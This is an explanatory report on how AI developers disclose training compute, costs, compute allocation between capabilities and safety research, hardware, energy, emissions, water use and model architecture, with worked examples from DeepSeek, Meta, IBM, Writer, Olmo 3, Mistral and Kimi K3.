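The limit is relative because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. If the original developer hasn't disclosed its training compute, and the modifying company can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model). Nondisclosure can therefore change how much compute another company can use before it acquires legal duties. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, it would cut that amount to a quarter.

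### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and $294,000

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, clearly explained what its best-known cost figure covered, but much of the press misread it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the context and 5,000 for post-training, all on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to get $5.576 million. The report says this figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

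The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips, because it follows the convention of valuing GPU-hours at a rental price rather than recording what DeepSeek paid. DeepSeek also used an internal version of R1, its reasoning model, to write some of V3's post-training data, but the table has no entry for training that version.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3's base model. Many news reports gave the V3 figure as the cost of developing R1, or of DeepSeek's whole effort, and compared it with the billions of dollars that American companies were investing in AI. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors reconsidered how many chips the industry would need. A few days later SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history.

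V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens come to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a twelfth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, counted in nearly the same way. The press was therefore right that DeepSeek had trained a strong model with little compute, but wrong to compare the cost of one model's final run with other companies' total investment.

In a Nature paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of R1 at $294,000, for 147,000 H800 GPU-hours at the same $2 an hour. About 41,000 of those hours went to R1, 5,000 to creating fine-tuning data and 101,000 to R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. Reuters reported that the model had cost "just $294,000 to train", but that figure covers only the work done after the base model. The published figure is 5% of the roughly $5.9 million that R1 cost with the base model included.

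In January the press reported the cost of the base model as the cost of R1, and in September it reported the cost of everything except the base model. Neither figure includes the research behind the models. DeepSeek stated the limits of the first figure within a few lines of the table, but people quoting a number can easily leave out a caveat in the next paragraph. A developer can reduce that risk by putting the scope in the same phrase as the figure, for example "$5.6 million for the final training run of V3, at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding research".

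### How much experiments add

IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI models to businesses, each gave the Foundation Model Transparency Index a breakdown of their costs in 2025. IBM's came to about $10 million in total. A reader who saw only that total could compare it with the $5.6 million for DeepSeek's V3 and conclude that IBM had trained the more expensive model, even though IBM's figure covers development and DeepSeek's covers only a final run. The two breakdowns also suggest that companies much smaller than the leading developers can do this accounting.

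At those leading developers, experiments can cost far more than the final run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in the previous year, and that only a minority of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. One company's ratio in one year can't serve as a general multiplier, but it shows that adding up a large developer's final runs can greatly underestimate its research budget.

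### From one model to the whole company

Experiments often serve several models, so reporting them as a share of the company's computing power is simpler than dividing them among its models. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much as V3's $5.6 million about every 75 minutes.

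Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers the share of the company's AI research and development (R&D) that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The allocation figures are for one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6% of the compute for AI R&D that week went to safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) by IT之家, a Chinese technology news site.

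The 6% is safety research's share of R&D compute, so it excludes compute used to serve customers. Anthropic also left out work that improves both safety and capability, and the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers the estimate conservative for these reasons. The company also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage doesn't measure overall effort. For example, a team may spend months studying how a model works internally while using very few chips.

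Sources disagree about what a second number, 12%, measures. IT之家 gives it as the share of safety research within the R&D that AI carries out, as does Park (2026) in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a post on a Korean software forum. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven work made up 12% of all R&D compute. On the first reading, safety's share of AI-driven R&D is twice its share of R&D overall, but on the second, the number doesn't measure safety research at all. The figure is therefore ambiguous unless it is quoted with its numerator and denominator.

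Anthropic presented the measurements as prototypes. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams have. Park notes that outsiders would need the definition of each category and the chance to rerun the classification on a random sample of the records to check the allocation figure.

Even the total can be uncertain, because a company's compute has no obvious boundary. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Epoch AI counts the computing power a developer uses, rather than what it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. Cloud companies such as Microsoft also run OpenAI's models for their own customers, on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including this computing power would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%,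 and by 50% at most. A 25% increase would lower R&D's share of the total from, say, 60% to 48%, even if OpenAI did nothing differently.

### The proposal for audited allocation disclosures

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wants every frontier developer to regularly publish audited figures on how it uses its compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 10 November 2026) proposes that companies classify their compute by use, such as AI R&D, safety R&D and serving customers, and that third-party auditors verify the result, ideally with government support.

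Lifland's main purpose is pacing, which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. A company might promise to devote no more than a fixed share of its compute to AI R&D, or to wait before using a new model internally. Outsiders can check the first promise only if they know what the company's chips are doing, and the second only if they can distinguish internal from external use. Lifland concludes that nearly every proposal short of switching the chips off requires verifying how compute is allocated, although he has medium confidence in the overall argument.

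He also argues that controlling the large training runs isn't enough. If a rule delayed those runs while research continued, better methods would accumulate unused, and capability could jump once the runs resumed. Training compute for individual models wouldn't reveal this build-up, because the research behind it isn't part of any final run.

The figures would be useful to people with no interest in pacing. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that AI itself accounted for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's R&D. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as its researchers became more productive. In a model where progress depends on both labour and compute, allowing for such an expansion reduces AI's share to below 50%. Tadepalli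 has to assume how much the compute grew, which regular disclosures would make it possible to measure.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out a procedure a week after Lifland's article. The company logs the GPU-hours of every job, along with details such as the type of chip, who started the job and, for research, the code and datasets. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent in H100 hours, and sorts the jobs into categories using both AI and human reviewers. It then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with the method, the conversion ratios and an estimated error rate, and an outside auditor verifies them. Their illustrative disclosure looks like this:

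| Category | Share of all compute | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | Training more capable models, and the data and experiments for this |
| Serving customers | 19% | Customers' use that doesn't feed back into training |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | Conversations and other output that the company later trains on |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | Monitoring for misuse |
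| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | Research with minimal effect on capability |
| Idle | 7% | Spare chips, downtime and equipment not yet in use |

The 4% for non-capabilities R&D is a share of all compute. As a share of the two R&D categories combined, it is about 6%, the same as Anthropic's figure for safety research. A company that reported 4% and one that reported 6% could therefore be dividing their compute the same way.

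### The difficulty of classifying the work

The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Training a model to admit when it doesn't know something, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capability as capabilities compute, even if it also improves safety, but they acknowledge that the term is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases.

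Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, even when they disagree about how useful a project is. They reject counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, even though that definition would meet this condition. They want a limit on capabilities work to leave companies free to spend the rest of their compute on safety, and they value customer access because it spreads information about what the models can do. In doubtful cases they would still rather count harmless work as capabilities work than leave capabilities work uncounted, and they don't much mind how anyone classifies work that needs little compute.

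This preference is reasonable for enforcing a limit, but it makes Anthropic's 6% and the 4% in the example closer to minimums than to best estimates of safety work. A company whose safety researchers mainly develop methods that also improve its products would report a very low share, and it would be unfair to judge its concern for safety by that figure.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to devote a minimum share of compute to safety and to publish all the code and outputs from it, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check that companies published this work, but wouldn't need to judge whether each project served safety or capability, because a company has little reason to develop a commercial advantage in work that its competitors can read. The exceptions would still need judgement, since some safety research produces results that are dangerous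 to publish.

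## Reporting hardware, training time, energy and emissions

Developers calculate energy use and emissions from the same records as training compute, which show which chips they used, how many, and for how long. Each step in the calculation from chip use to emissions adds an assumption, so two developers with identical training runs can publish quite different figures.

### What a hardware statement should contain

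A usable statement gives the chip type, the number of chips, the start-to-finish duration, the GPU-hours, and the chips' owner or cloud provider. Pebble's would fit on one line: "final run on 8 H100s for 10.4 hours (83 GPU-hours), rented from CloudCo in Texas". Developers often leave out an item or two, perhaps because they seem to follow from the others.

They usually don't. Meta reports 7.38 million H100 GPU-hours for pretraining Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, on its own clusters, but neither the number of chips nor the duration. Scout's share of 5.0 million GPU-hours could mean 2,000 chips for 104 days or 20,000 chips for ten days, and few companies could do the second. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which scores Meta's answers for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, gives no point for hardware for this reason. (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation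 Models.)

Researchers can also use reported durations to track how training time changes across models, which they can't do from GPU-hours alone. Epoch AI used durations for 38 of the largest language models to show that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. If the trend continues, the largest runs will reach that limit around 2027, after which developers could increase training compute only by using more or faster chips.

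Developers also need to report how many chips of each type they used. According to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), the Israeli company AI21 Labs used 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 Google TPUv4 chips over eight weeks for its Jurassic-2 model. AI21 also reported a total of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so readers can calculate that this was only about 15% of what the chips could have performed in that time. Some of the chips may have been idle or doing other work.

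A year later AI21 was much vaguer about its Jamba model. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* quotes "about 1,500 processors", a mixture of A100s, H100s and TPUv4s, with roughly 60% from Nvidia. About 900 of the chips were therefore Nvidia's, but AI21 didn't say how many were A100s and how many were H100s, which are about three times as fast. The report also gives no duration, so readers can't calculate the chip-hours. AI21 still received the point for hardware.

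A developer that reports every item should check that the figures are consistent. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM gives 768 H100s, 120 days and 832,102 GPU-hours for its Granite 3.0 8B model. But running 768 chips for 120 days would take about 2.2 million GPU-hours, and the reported total would cover only about 45 days on that many chips. IBM doesn't explain the difference, but the 120 days may include pauses, or IBM may have used fewer chips for part of the time.

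Writer's figures for its Palmyra X5 model have a more serious problem. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* lists 512 GPUs, four weeks and 340,000 GPU-hours, which are consistent. However, Writer describes the chips as a mixture of A100s and H100s in one answer and as H100s in another, and neither description fits the reported training compute of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even 512 H100s would have had to run at 99% of their dense 16-bit peak for the whole four weeks. Training in FP8 would reduce that to a more plausible 50%, but A100s don't support FP8 and Writer doesn't mention using it. At least one of the figures is probably wrong. Stanford CRFM gave both IBM and Writer full marks for compute, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a company's figures are consistent.

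### From GPU-hours to energy

The energy calculation has three factors:

energy = GPU-hours × power per GPU × overhead

Overhead is the electricity used by everything except the GPUs. Some of it powers other server components, such as CPUs, memory and network equipment. The rest goes to cooling and power supply, and developers usually express this part as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment.

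For Llama 4, Meta reports 7.38 million GPU-hours and a power of 700 watts per GPU. Multiplying the two gives about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours (kWh), or 5,200 megawatt-hours (MWh), but Meta does not state this total. Stanford CRFM did not award the point for energy because watts measure the rate at which a chip uses energy, not the amount it used, although readers can calculate the amount from Meta's figures.

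It is unclear whether the 700 watts includes overhead. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's documentation, describes the figure as the peak power per GPU "adjusted for power usage efficiency". But 700 watts is the H100's rated maximum before any adjustment, so Meta either made no adjustment or applied one it doesn't show.

Assuming that GPUs draw their rated 700 watts throughout a run usually overstates their consumption, and leaving out overhead understates the data centre's. For Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, instead measured each GPU's power more than once a second. They then multiplied by 1.74 for the other server and network equipment, an estimate from Epoch AI, and by a PUE of 1.2. Pretraining the larger model took 1.05 million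 GPU-hours and 1,423 MWh, or about 1.36 kWh per GPU-hour.

At that rate, Llama 4 would have used about 10,000 MWh, nearly twice the total from Meta's figures. Meta's data centres may well be more efficient, but the estimate depends heavily on how overhead is treated. The table shows the same steps for four disclosures, all limited to final training runs.

| Model | GPU-hours | Power and overhead | Energy | Energy per GPU-hour | Carbon intensity | Emissions |
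|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 7.38 million | 700 W, overhead unclear | 5,200 MWh (implied) | 0.70 kWh | 0.39 kg/kWh (implied) | 1,999 t |
| Granite 3.0 8B | 832,102 | 700 W × 1.3 | 757 MWh | 0.91 kWh | 0.39 kg/kWh | 295 t |
| Palmyra X5 | 340,000 | 400 W including overhead | 140 MWh | 0.41 kWh | 0.39 kg/kWh | 55 t |
| Olmo 3, all final runs | 1.49 million | Measured power × 2.09 | 1,947 MWh | 1.31 kWh | 0.33 kg/kWh | 647 t |

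Energy per GPU-hour varies by a factor of more than three, although all four developers used H100s for at least part of the training. Most of that variation probably comes from different assumptions rather than different hardware. Writer, for example, assumed an average of 400 watts for an "A100-equivalent" GPU. If its chips were H100s drawing their rated 700 watts, they would have used 238 MWh before any overhead, 1.7 times the published figure.

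Measured power matters even more in reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues found that the chips generating answers drew about 600 watts each, while those updating the model drew only 130 to 220 watts. The updating chips drew less because they spent about three-quarters of the time waiting for answers. Assuming 700 watts for them would overstate their consumption three to five times.

Developers should also be careful with the sample answer in the Transparency Index, which converts training FLOP into energy at 3.74 × 10²¹ FLOP per MWh for an A100. This factor assumes that the A100 runs at its full dense speed while drawing 300 watts, and it leaves out overhead. At 40% utilisation, the energy would be 2.5 times as high before any overhead.

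### From energy to emissions

Emissions are calculated by multiplying the energy used by the carbon intensity of the electricity. Carbon intensity is the mass of greenhouse gases emitted per kWh, expressed as the amount of CO₂ that would cause the same warming (CO₂-equivalent). Meta reports 1,999 tonnes for Llama 4. Dividing this by 5.2 million kWh gives a carbon intensity of about 0.39 kg per kWh, and the figures for Scout and Maverick each give the same result.

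IBM and Writer also used 0.39 kg per kWh, which they identify as the US average. Meta may therefore have used a national average instead of the value for the grids that supplied its clusters. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues obtained a local value of 0.332 from the data centre's operator and its electricity supplier in Texas. With that value, Llama 4's emissions would drop to about 1,700 tonnes.

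Differences between countries are far larger. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) lists 520 MWh of energy and 30 tonnes of emissions for BLOOM, which was trained in France, where most electricity is nuclear. It lists 1,287 MWh and 552 tonnes for GPT-3, which used two and a half times as much energy but caused 18 times the emissions. If a developer reports emissions without energy, readers can't tell whether a low figure comes from an efficient training run or low-carbon electricity.

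Dividing emissions by energy is also a quick way to check for mistakes. The same table lists 356 MWh and 14 tonnes for Meta's first Llama 7B model, which implies 0.04 kg per kWh. That is a tenth of the American average, so the energy figure is probably about ten times too high.

Meta reports location-based emissions of 1,999 tonnes for Llama 4 and market-based emissions of zero. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of a grid. The market-based figure depends on the company's contracts for electricity, including certificates that each represent one MWh of renewable generation. Meta states that it matches 100% of its electricity use with clean and renewable energy, so its market-based emissions are zero regardless of how much training it does.

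The certificates used in market-based accounting can come from a wind farm in another region that generated its power at another time of day. Luccioni and colleagues argue that this accounting lets companies significantly under-report their emissions, and want location-based figures to be mandatory. Long-term contracts can help to pay for new wind and solar farms, and a location-based figure gives a company little credit for that. That is a reason to describe the contracts, but a market-based figure of zero still doesn't show how much electricity a model took to train. Meta publishes both figures, which is sound as long as nobody quotes the zero alone.

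Emissions figures also depend on which computation is counted. The final runs of Olmo 3 caused 647 tonnes of emissions, but the whole project caused 4,251. Experiments and failed runs account for 2,757 tonnes of that total, generating synthetic data for 675, and manufacturing the hardware for 172. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) likewise covers the whole development of the speech model Moshi, starting from its first experiments. Meta, IBM and Writer report only final runs.

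Converting emissions into household equivalents doesn't make them easier to compare, because papers use different conversion rates. Wan and colleagues equate Llama 4's 1,999 tonnes with the annual electricity use of 268 American homes, while Morrison and colleagues equate Olmo 3's 4,251 tonnes with the annual use of 847 homes. The first comparison assumes about 7.5 tonnes per home and the second about 5.

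### Water and the manufacture of chips

Data centres may evaporate water for cooling, and many power stations use water to generate the electricity. Developers disagree about which of these to count. IBM multiplied its energy use by 2.83 litres per kWh, measured at its own data centre, and reported 2.1 million litres. Writer used 0.2 litres per kWh, a published value for cooling, and described its result of 30,000 litres as a lower bound. Olmo 3's data centre cools its chips in a closed loop that consumes no water, so counting only cooling would have given zero. The model's developers also counted the water used to generate electricity for the chips, and reported almost 16 million litres for the whole project.

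The environmental impact of making chips is harder to estimate because GPU makers don't publish it, according to Morrison and colleagues. They use a rough value of 0.013 kg of CO₂-equivalent per GPU-hour, which spreads the emissions from making a chip over four years of use. Manufacturers could provide better data. Google, for example, has published a life-cycle assessment of its own TPU chips, from production to disposal, as Luccioni and colleagues point out.

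The French developer Mistral attempted the broadest accounting for a commercial model. In Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), the company published the results of a life-cycle analysis of its model Large 2, which it carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency, ADEME. Two other consultancies reviewed the work. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, found it more detailed than anything he had seen from the other large AI labs. It reports three impacts:

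| Impact | Large 2, as of January 2025 | One 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 t CO₂-equivalent | 1.14 g |
| Water | 281,000 m³ | 45 ml |
| Depletion of minerals and metals | 660 kg antimony-equivalent | 0.16 mg |

The last row converts every material into the amount of antimony, a scarce element, that would deplete natural reserves equally if extracted. A kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kg of antimony, so 660 kg of antimony is equivalent to about 280 kg of gold.

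Mistral used location-based electricity emissions and included processors, cooling and the manufacture of servers. Its figures for a single answer exclude users' devices. Mistral had to approximate the emissions from manufacturing GPUs, which it says are a significant portion of the total. For Olmo 3, manufacturing accounts for only 4% of emissions. The two studies also differ in other ways, but outsiders can't tell which manufacturing estimate is more accurate without data from GPU makers.

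It is also unclear what the first column of numbers covers. Mistral calls it the footprint of training Large 2, but says it applies "after 18 months of usage", which suggests that it includes customers' use of the model. The 18 months can't refer to Large 2 alone, because Mistral released it in July 2024, six months before the cut-off date. Mistral recommends calculating what share of a model's total impact comes from its use, but treats publishing that share as optional and doesn't state it in the announcement.

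Mistral's 20,400 tonnes can't be compared with Llama 4's 1,999 tonnes because Mistral's figure includes manufacturing and probably use, while Meta's covers the electricity for two pretraining runs. Mistral's announcement also omits GPU-hours, the number of chips and total energy use, so readers can't recalculate its figure to cover only what Meta counted. Publishing the inputs is more important when a study adds more impacts together.

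### How many models have environmental data

Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and the first quarter of 2025, using Epoch AI's database and each model's papers, model cards and announcements. They sorted the models into three groups. Direct disclosure means the developer reported energy or emissions, whether measured or estimated. Indirect disclosure means the developer reported training compute or released the weights, which lets outsiders estimate the impact of training or use. The remaining models had neither kind of disclosure.

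From 2010 to 2018, no developer disclosed environmental data directly, though 17% of models had indirect disclosure. Transparency then improved, and direct disclosure peaked in 2022 at 10% of that year's models. It fell sharply as companies began to treat their models as commercial products, and by early 2025 most new models again had neither kind of disclosure.

Even these numbers somewhat overstate disclosure of training energy. A model counts as indirectly disclosed if only its weights are public, but weights help outsiders measure the energy needed to run a model, not to train it. The sample also shifted from mainly academic models to mainly commercial ones, so the decline doesn't mean that the same developers became more secretive.

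A second analysis covers the use of models on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers can use many companies' models. In May 2025, one of the 20 most used models there had direct disclosure (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) and three had indirect disclosure. Models with no disclosure processed 84% of the tokens. Luccioni and colleagues conclude that most users of language models have no information about the models' environmental impact. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical users, but including the people who use ChatGPT directly would hardly improve the result, since OpenAI discloses none of this information.

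When developers don't publish emissions data, people rely on old estimates. In 2019, Strubell and colleagues estimated emissions of 284 tonnes for an automated search for the best model design, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. Journalists repeated this figure as the footprint of training AI models in general. It was far too high for most models of the time, and training some of them emitted only a few kilograms. It is also far too low for the largest recent models, such as the Llama 3 family, for which Meta reported 11,390 tonnes, 40 times as much.

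Later evidence shows little improvement. Wan and colleagues found in December 2025 that 10 of 13 companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, disclosed none of the key environmental information about building their main model. The exceptions were IBM, Writer and Meta. In May 2026, Morrison and colleagues described the costs of development as almost entirely unreported. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) proposes a standard format for reporting the energy use, water use and emissions of the many models that people build from open-weight ones, because these data are rarely reported in a comparable way.

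Company-wide reporting is no better. According to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of a Bloomberg investigation in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI don't publish full sustainability reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have started hiring specialists and preparing for a Californian law on corporate emissions, and the first disclosures are expected from 2027. However, a company-wide total won't show how much any one model contributed.

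### When there is no standard, or the cloud provider has the data

Developers can reasonably object that no agreed method exists. Mistral describes its study as a first approximation because there are no standards for the environmental accounting of language models and no public data on the impact of components such as GPUs. The table of four disclosures supports this objection, because a developer that includes all overhead looks worse than one that leaves it out, even if their runs were identical.

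Mistral published anyway, using general standards for life-cycle analysis and greenhouse gas accounting and a French method for "frugal AI". Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization are working on formal AI standards, but Luccioni and colleagues expect these to take years. They argue that provisional methods are useful in the meantime and can shape the eventual standards. *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) considers highly ambitious international regulation unrealistic for now and puts more hope in labels and voluntary measures. It points to the Coalition for Sustainable AI, launched by France and two United Nations agencies in 2025, which offers guides and tools for measuring and reporting.

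The objection is strongest for water and chip manufacture, where developers disagree about what to count or have no good data. It is weak for energy and doesn't apply to GPU-hours. A developer that publishes its GPU-hours, power, overhead and carbon intensity separately lets readers apply any method, including a future standard.

Many developers rent their chips, which makes energy use and emissions harder to report. The provider knows how much electricity the data centre used, but the developer may see only a bill for GPU-hours. In greenhouse gas accounting, the emissions then usually count as Scope 3, the indirect emissions of a company's suppliers and customers, which are generally the hardest to measure.

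The Transparency Index allows for this. Wan and colleagues give a developer the point if it specifies which information it lacks and names the company that holds it. They generally also give the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the developer says so clearly. When asked about energy, carbon and water in 2025, AI21 referred to the sustainability programmes of its providers, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. It gave neither an estimate nor an explanation of what information it lacked, so Stanford CRFM awarded it no points.

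A lack of data from the providers doesn't fully explain AI21's answer. For Jurassic-2, which it trained with the same two providers, AI21 had reported energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kWh and emissions of "2-300" tonnes, presumably meaning 200 to 300. In 2025 it also stopped reporting training compute, which it could have calculated without a provider's help.

A developer that rents its chips can ask the provider for the missing values, as Morrison and colleagues did when they obtained the PUE, carbon intensity and water use for Olmo 3. If the provider refuses, the developer can use the national average for carbon intensity and state that the provider did not supply information about cleaner energy, as Writer did. This estimate is rough, but readers can replace the average with a better value once they know where the data centre is.

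## Describing the architecture and the amount of training data

Readers need a description of a model's architecture and the number of training tokens to calculate training compute and to judge whether the formula 6ND is accurate for that model. A developer can provide both itself, though if it rents its chips, it may have to ask the provider for energy data.

### What a complete description contains

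Pebble's developer could describe the whole model in nine lines. The table uses the version of Pebble trained partly on text generated by a larger model.

| Item | Entry for Pebble | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Dense transformer | Whether total and active parameters differ |
| Parameters | 1 billion total, all active | Memory needed, and arithmetic per token |
| Layers and width | 24 layers, width 1,800 | How the parameters are arranged, and how much attention adds to 6ND |
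| Attention | Full attention in every layer | How quickly the cost rises with the length of the text |
| Context length | 2,048 tokens throughout training | Whether the attention term matters |
| Vocabulary | 50,000 tokens | Size of the embedding table |
| Number format | 16-bit | Which peak speed to use in the hardware method |
| Stages and objectives | Next-token prediction on 20 billion tokens, then reinforcement learning | Which compute formula applies to each stage |
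| Parent or teacher | A 10-billion-parameter model wrote 10 billion tokens, and the developer kept 2 billion | Whether other models' compute contributed |

Even a parameter count needs a definition. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a mixture-of-experts model for Indian languages, gives an exact total of 31,749,975,232 parameters but two counts of active parameters. The lower count, 3.31 billion, follows Nvidia's convention of leaving out the input embedding, while the higher count, 3.75 billion, includes it. Using the higher count raises the 6ND estimate of training compute by 13%. The lower count is better for this estimate because looking up input embeddings takes no arithmetic.

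Lookup tables can also make up much of a model's parameter count. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a model with 69 billion parameters, of which 31.4 billion are in n-gram embeddings, tables with entries for short sequences of tokens. The model uses only 3.8 billion parameters for any one token.

The total parameter count still matters to anyone who wants to run the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 13 billion parameters but needs enough memory for 47 billion. The total is below the 56 billion that the name suggests because the eight experts share the attention layers.

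Neither the total nor the active parameter count is a reliable guide to capability. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the base version of V4-Flash outperforms the base version of the older V3.2 on a wide range of benchmarks, although it has fewer total parameters (284 billion versus 671 billion) and fewer active ones (13 billion versus 37 billion).

The type of attention matters more now that developers have moved away from the original design. With full attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention updates a fixed-size memory as the model reads, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. Sliding-window attention compares each token only with the most recent ones.

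Many models combine these types. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses linear attention in about three of every four layers. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains that Moonshot kept full attention in the remaining layers because linear attention is less expressive. The rule for attention's share of the compute, T/(8W), assumes full attention in every layer, so it would give a share about four times too high for K3.

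Developers often publish only the maximum context length, but calculating attention's share of the training compute requires the number of training tokens at each length. K3 can process 1,048,576 tokens at once, but Moonshot pretrained it in four stages, with contexts of 8,000, 64,000, 256,000 and finally a million tokens. A reader who applied the maximum to the whole run would greatly overestimate the compute.

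A description should also name any model from which the new one inherited parameters. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the basic design in two sentences, including 250 billion total and 15 billion active parameters, 48 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. It also says that some of the parameters came from Solar Open 1. The Commission's cumulative figure would have to include the compute used to train those parameters, and a reader couldn't work out that amount from the new model's size.

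### What downloadable weights reveal

An open-weight model's files store its parameters as tables of numbers, and the dimensions of these tables show most of its design. In the Indian-language model, for example, each ordinary expert consists of two tables of 2,688 by 1,856 numbers, or 9,977,856 parameters in total. Each of the 23 expert layers has 128 ordinary experts and one shared expert twice as large. The experts hold 29.8 billion of the model's 31.7 billion parameters.

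The active count also depends on how many experts the model uses for each token. It uses six of the 128 ordinary experts, and this number doesn't affect the dimensions of any expert. Outsiders can find such settings in the configuration file that developers normally release with the weights. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, a page of technical data on K3, uses that file to show which of K3's 93 layers have full attention: every fourth layer up to the 92nd, and the last.

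A good technical report can be almost as informative as the model's files. *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* (Rots, 2026) rebuilds K3's architecture in code from Moonshot's report. The rebuilt model has 2.778 trillion total and 104.1 billion active parameters, close to the 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion that Moonshot reports. But Rots had to choose values for nine settings that the report's main architecture table leaves out. A matching parameter count doesn't prove that a description is complete, because many settings don't affect the count.

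People can also draw the wrong conclusions about training from the files. K3's released weights use a 4-bit format, which Moonshot introduced at the fine-tuning stage, according to its model card. Anyone who assumed that pretraining used the same format would choose the wrong peak speed for the hardware method.

The amount of training data can't be read from a model's weights, and the developer may not disclose it. NVIDIA's catalogue page for Kimi K2.6, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, lists the size of the training data and how Moonshot collected it as "Undisclosed". Rots could rebuild K3's design but not reproduce its results, partly because the training data isn't available.

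### Counting the training tokens

A developer that trains on trillions of tokens usually has several token counts, but only the number the model trained on belongs in the compute formula 6ND. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9.3 trillion cleaned tokens available for pretraining, from which the developers made a mix of 5.93 trillion. Pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter model stopped after 5.5 trillion tokens of that mix. Using the whole pool in the formula would give an estimate of its pretraining compute 1.7 times the actual figure.

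The next stage, midtraining, used a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. The team trained two copies of the 32-billion-parameter model in parallel, each on 100 billion tokens, then merged the copies. The compute calculation should include the tokens used to train both copies, 200 billion in total.

Repeated text explains some of the differences between the pool and the mix. The pool has 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, but the mix has 152 billion, so the model processed those pages about 4.5 times on average. It processed the GitHub code about three times. Ettinger and colleagues avoided repeating any category more than roughly four to seven times, because further repetition soon brings little benefit.

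The token count in 6ND includes every repetition, but readers also need the number of unique tokens to judge how much the model could learn from the data. The unique count may matter more for mixture-of-experts models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that they overfit more to repeated data than dense models do, learning more of its particular details at the expense of patterns that apply to new text. The models it tested had at most about a billion active parameters, so the effect could differ in a model the size of K3.

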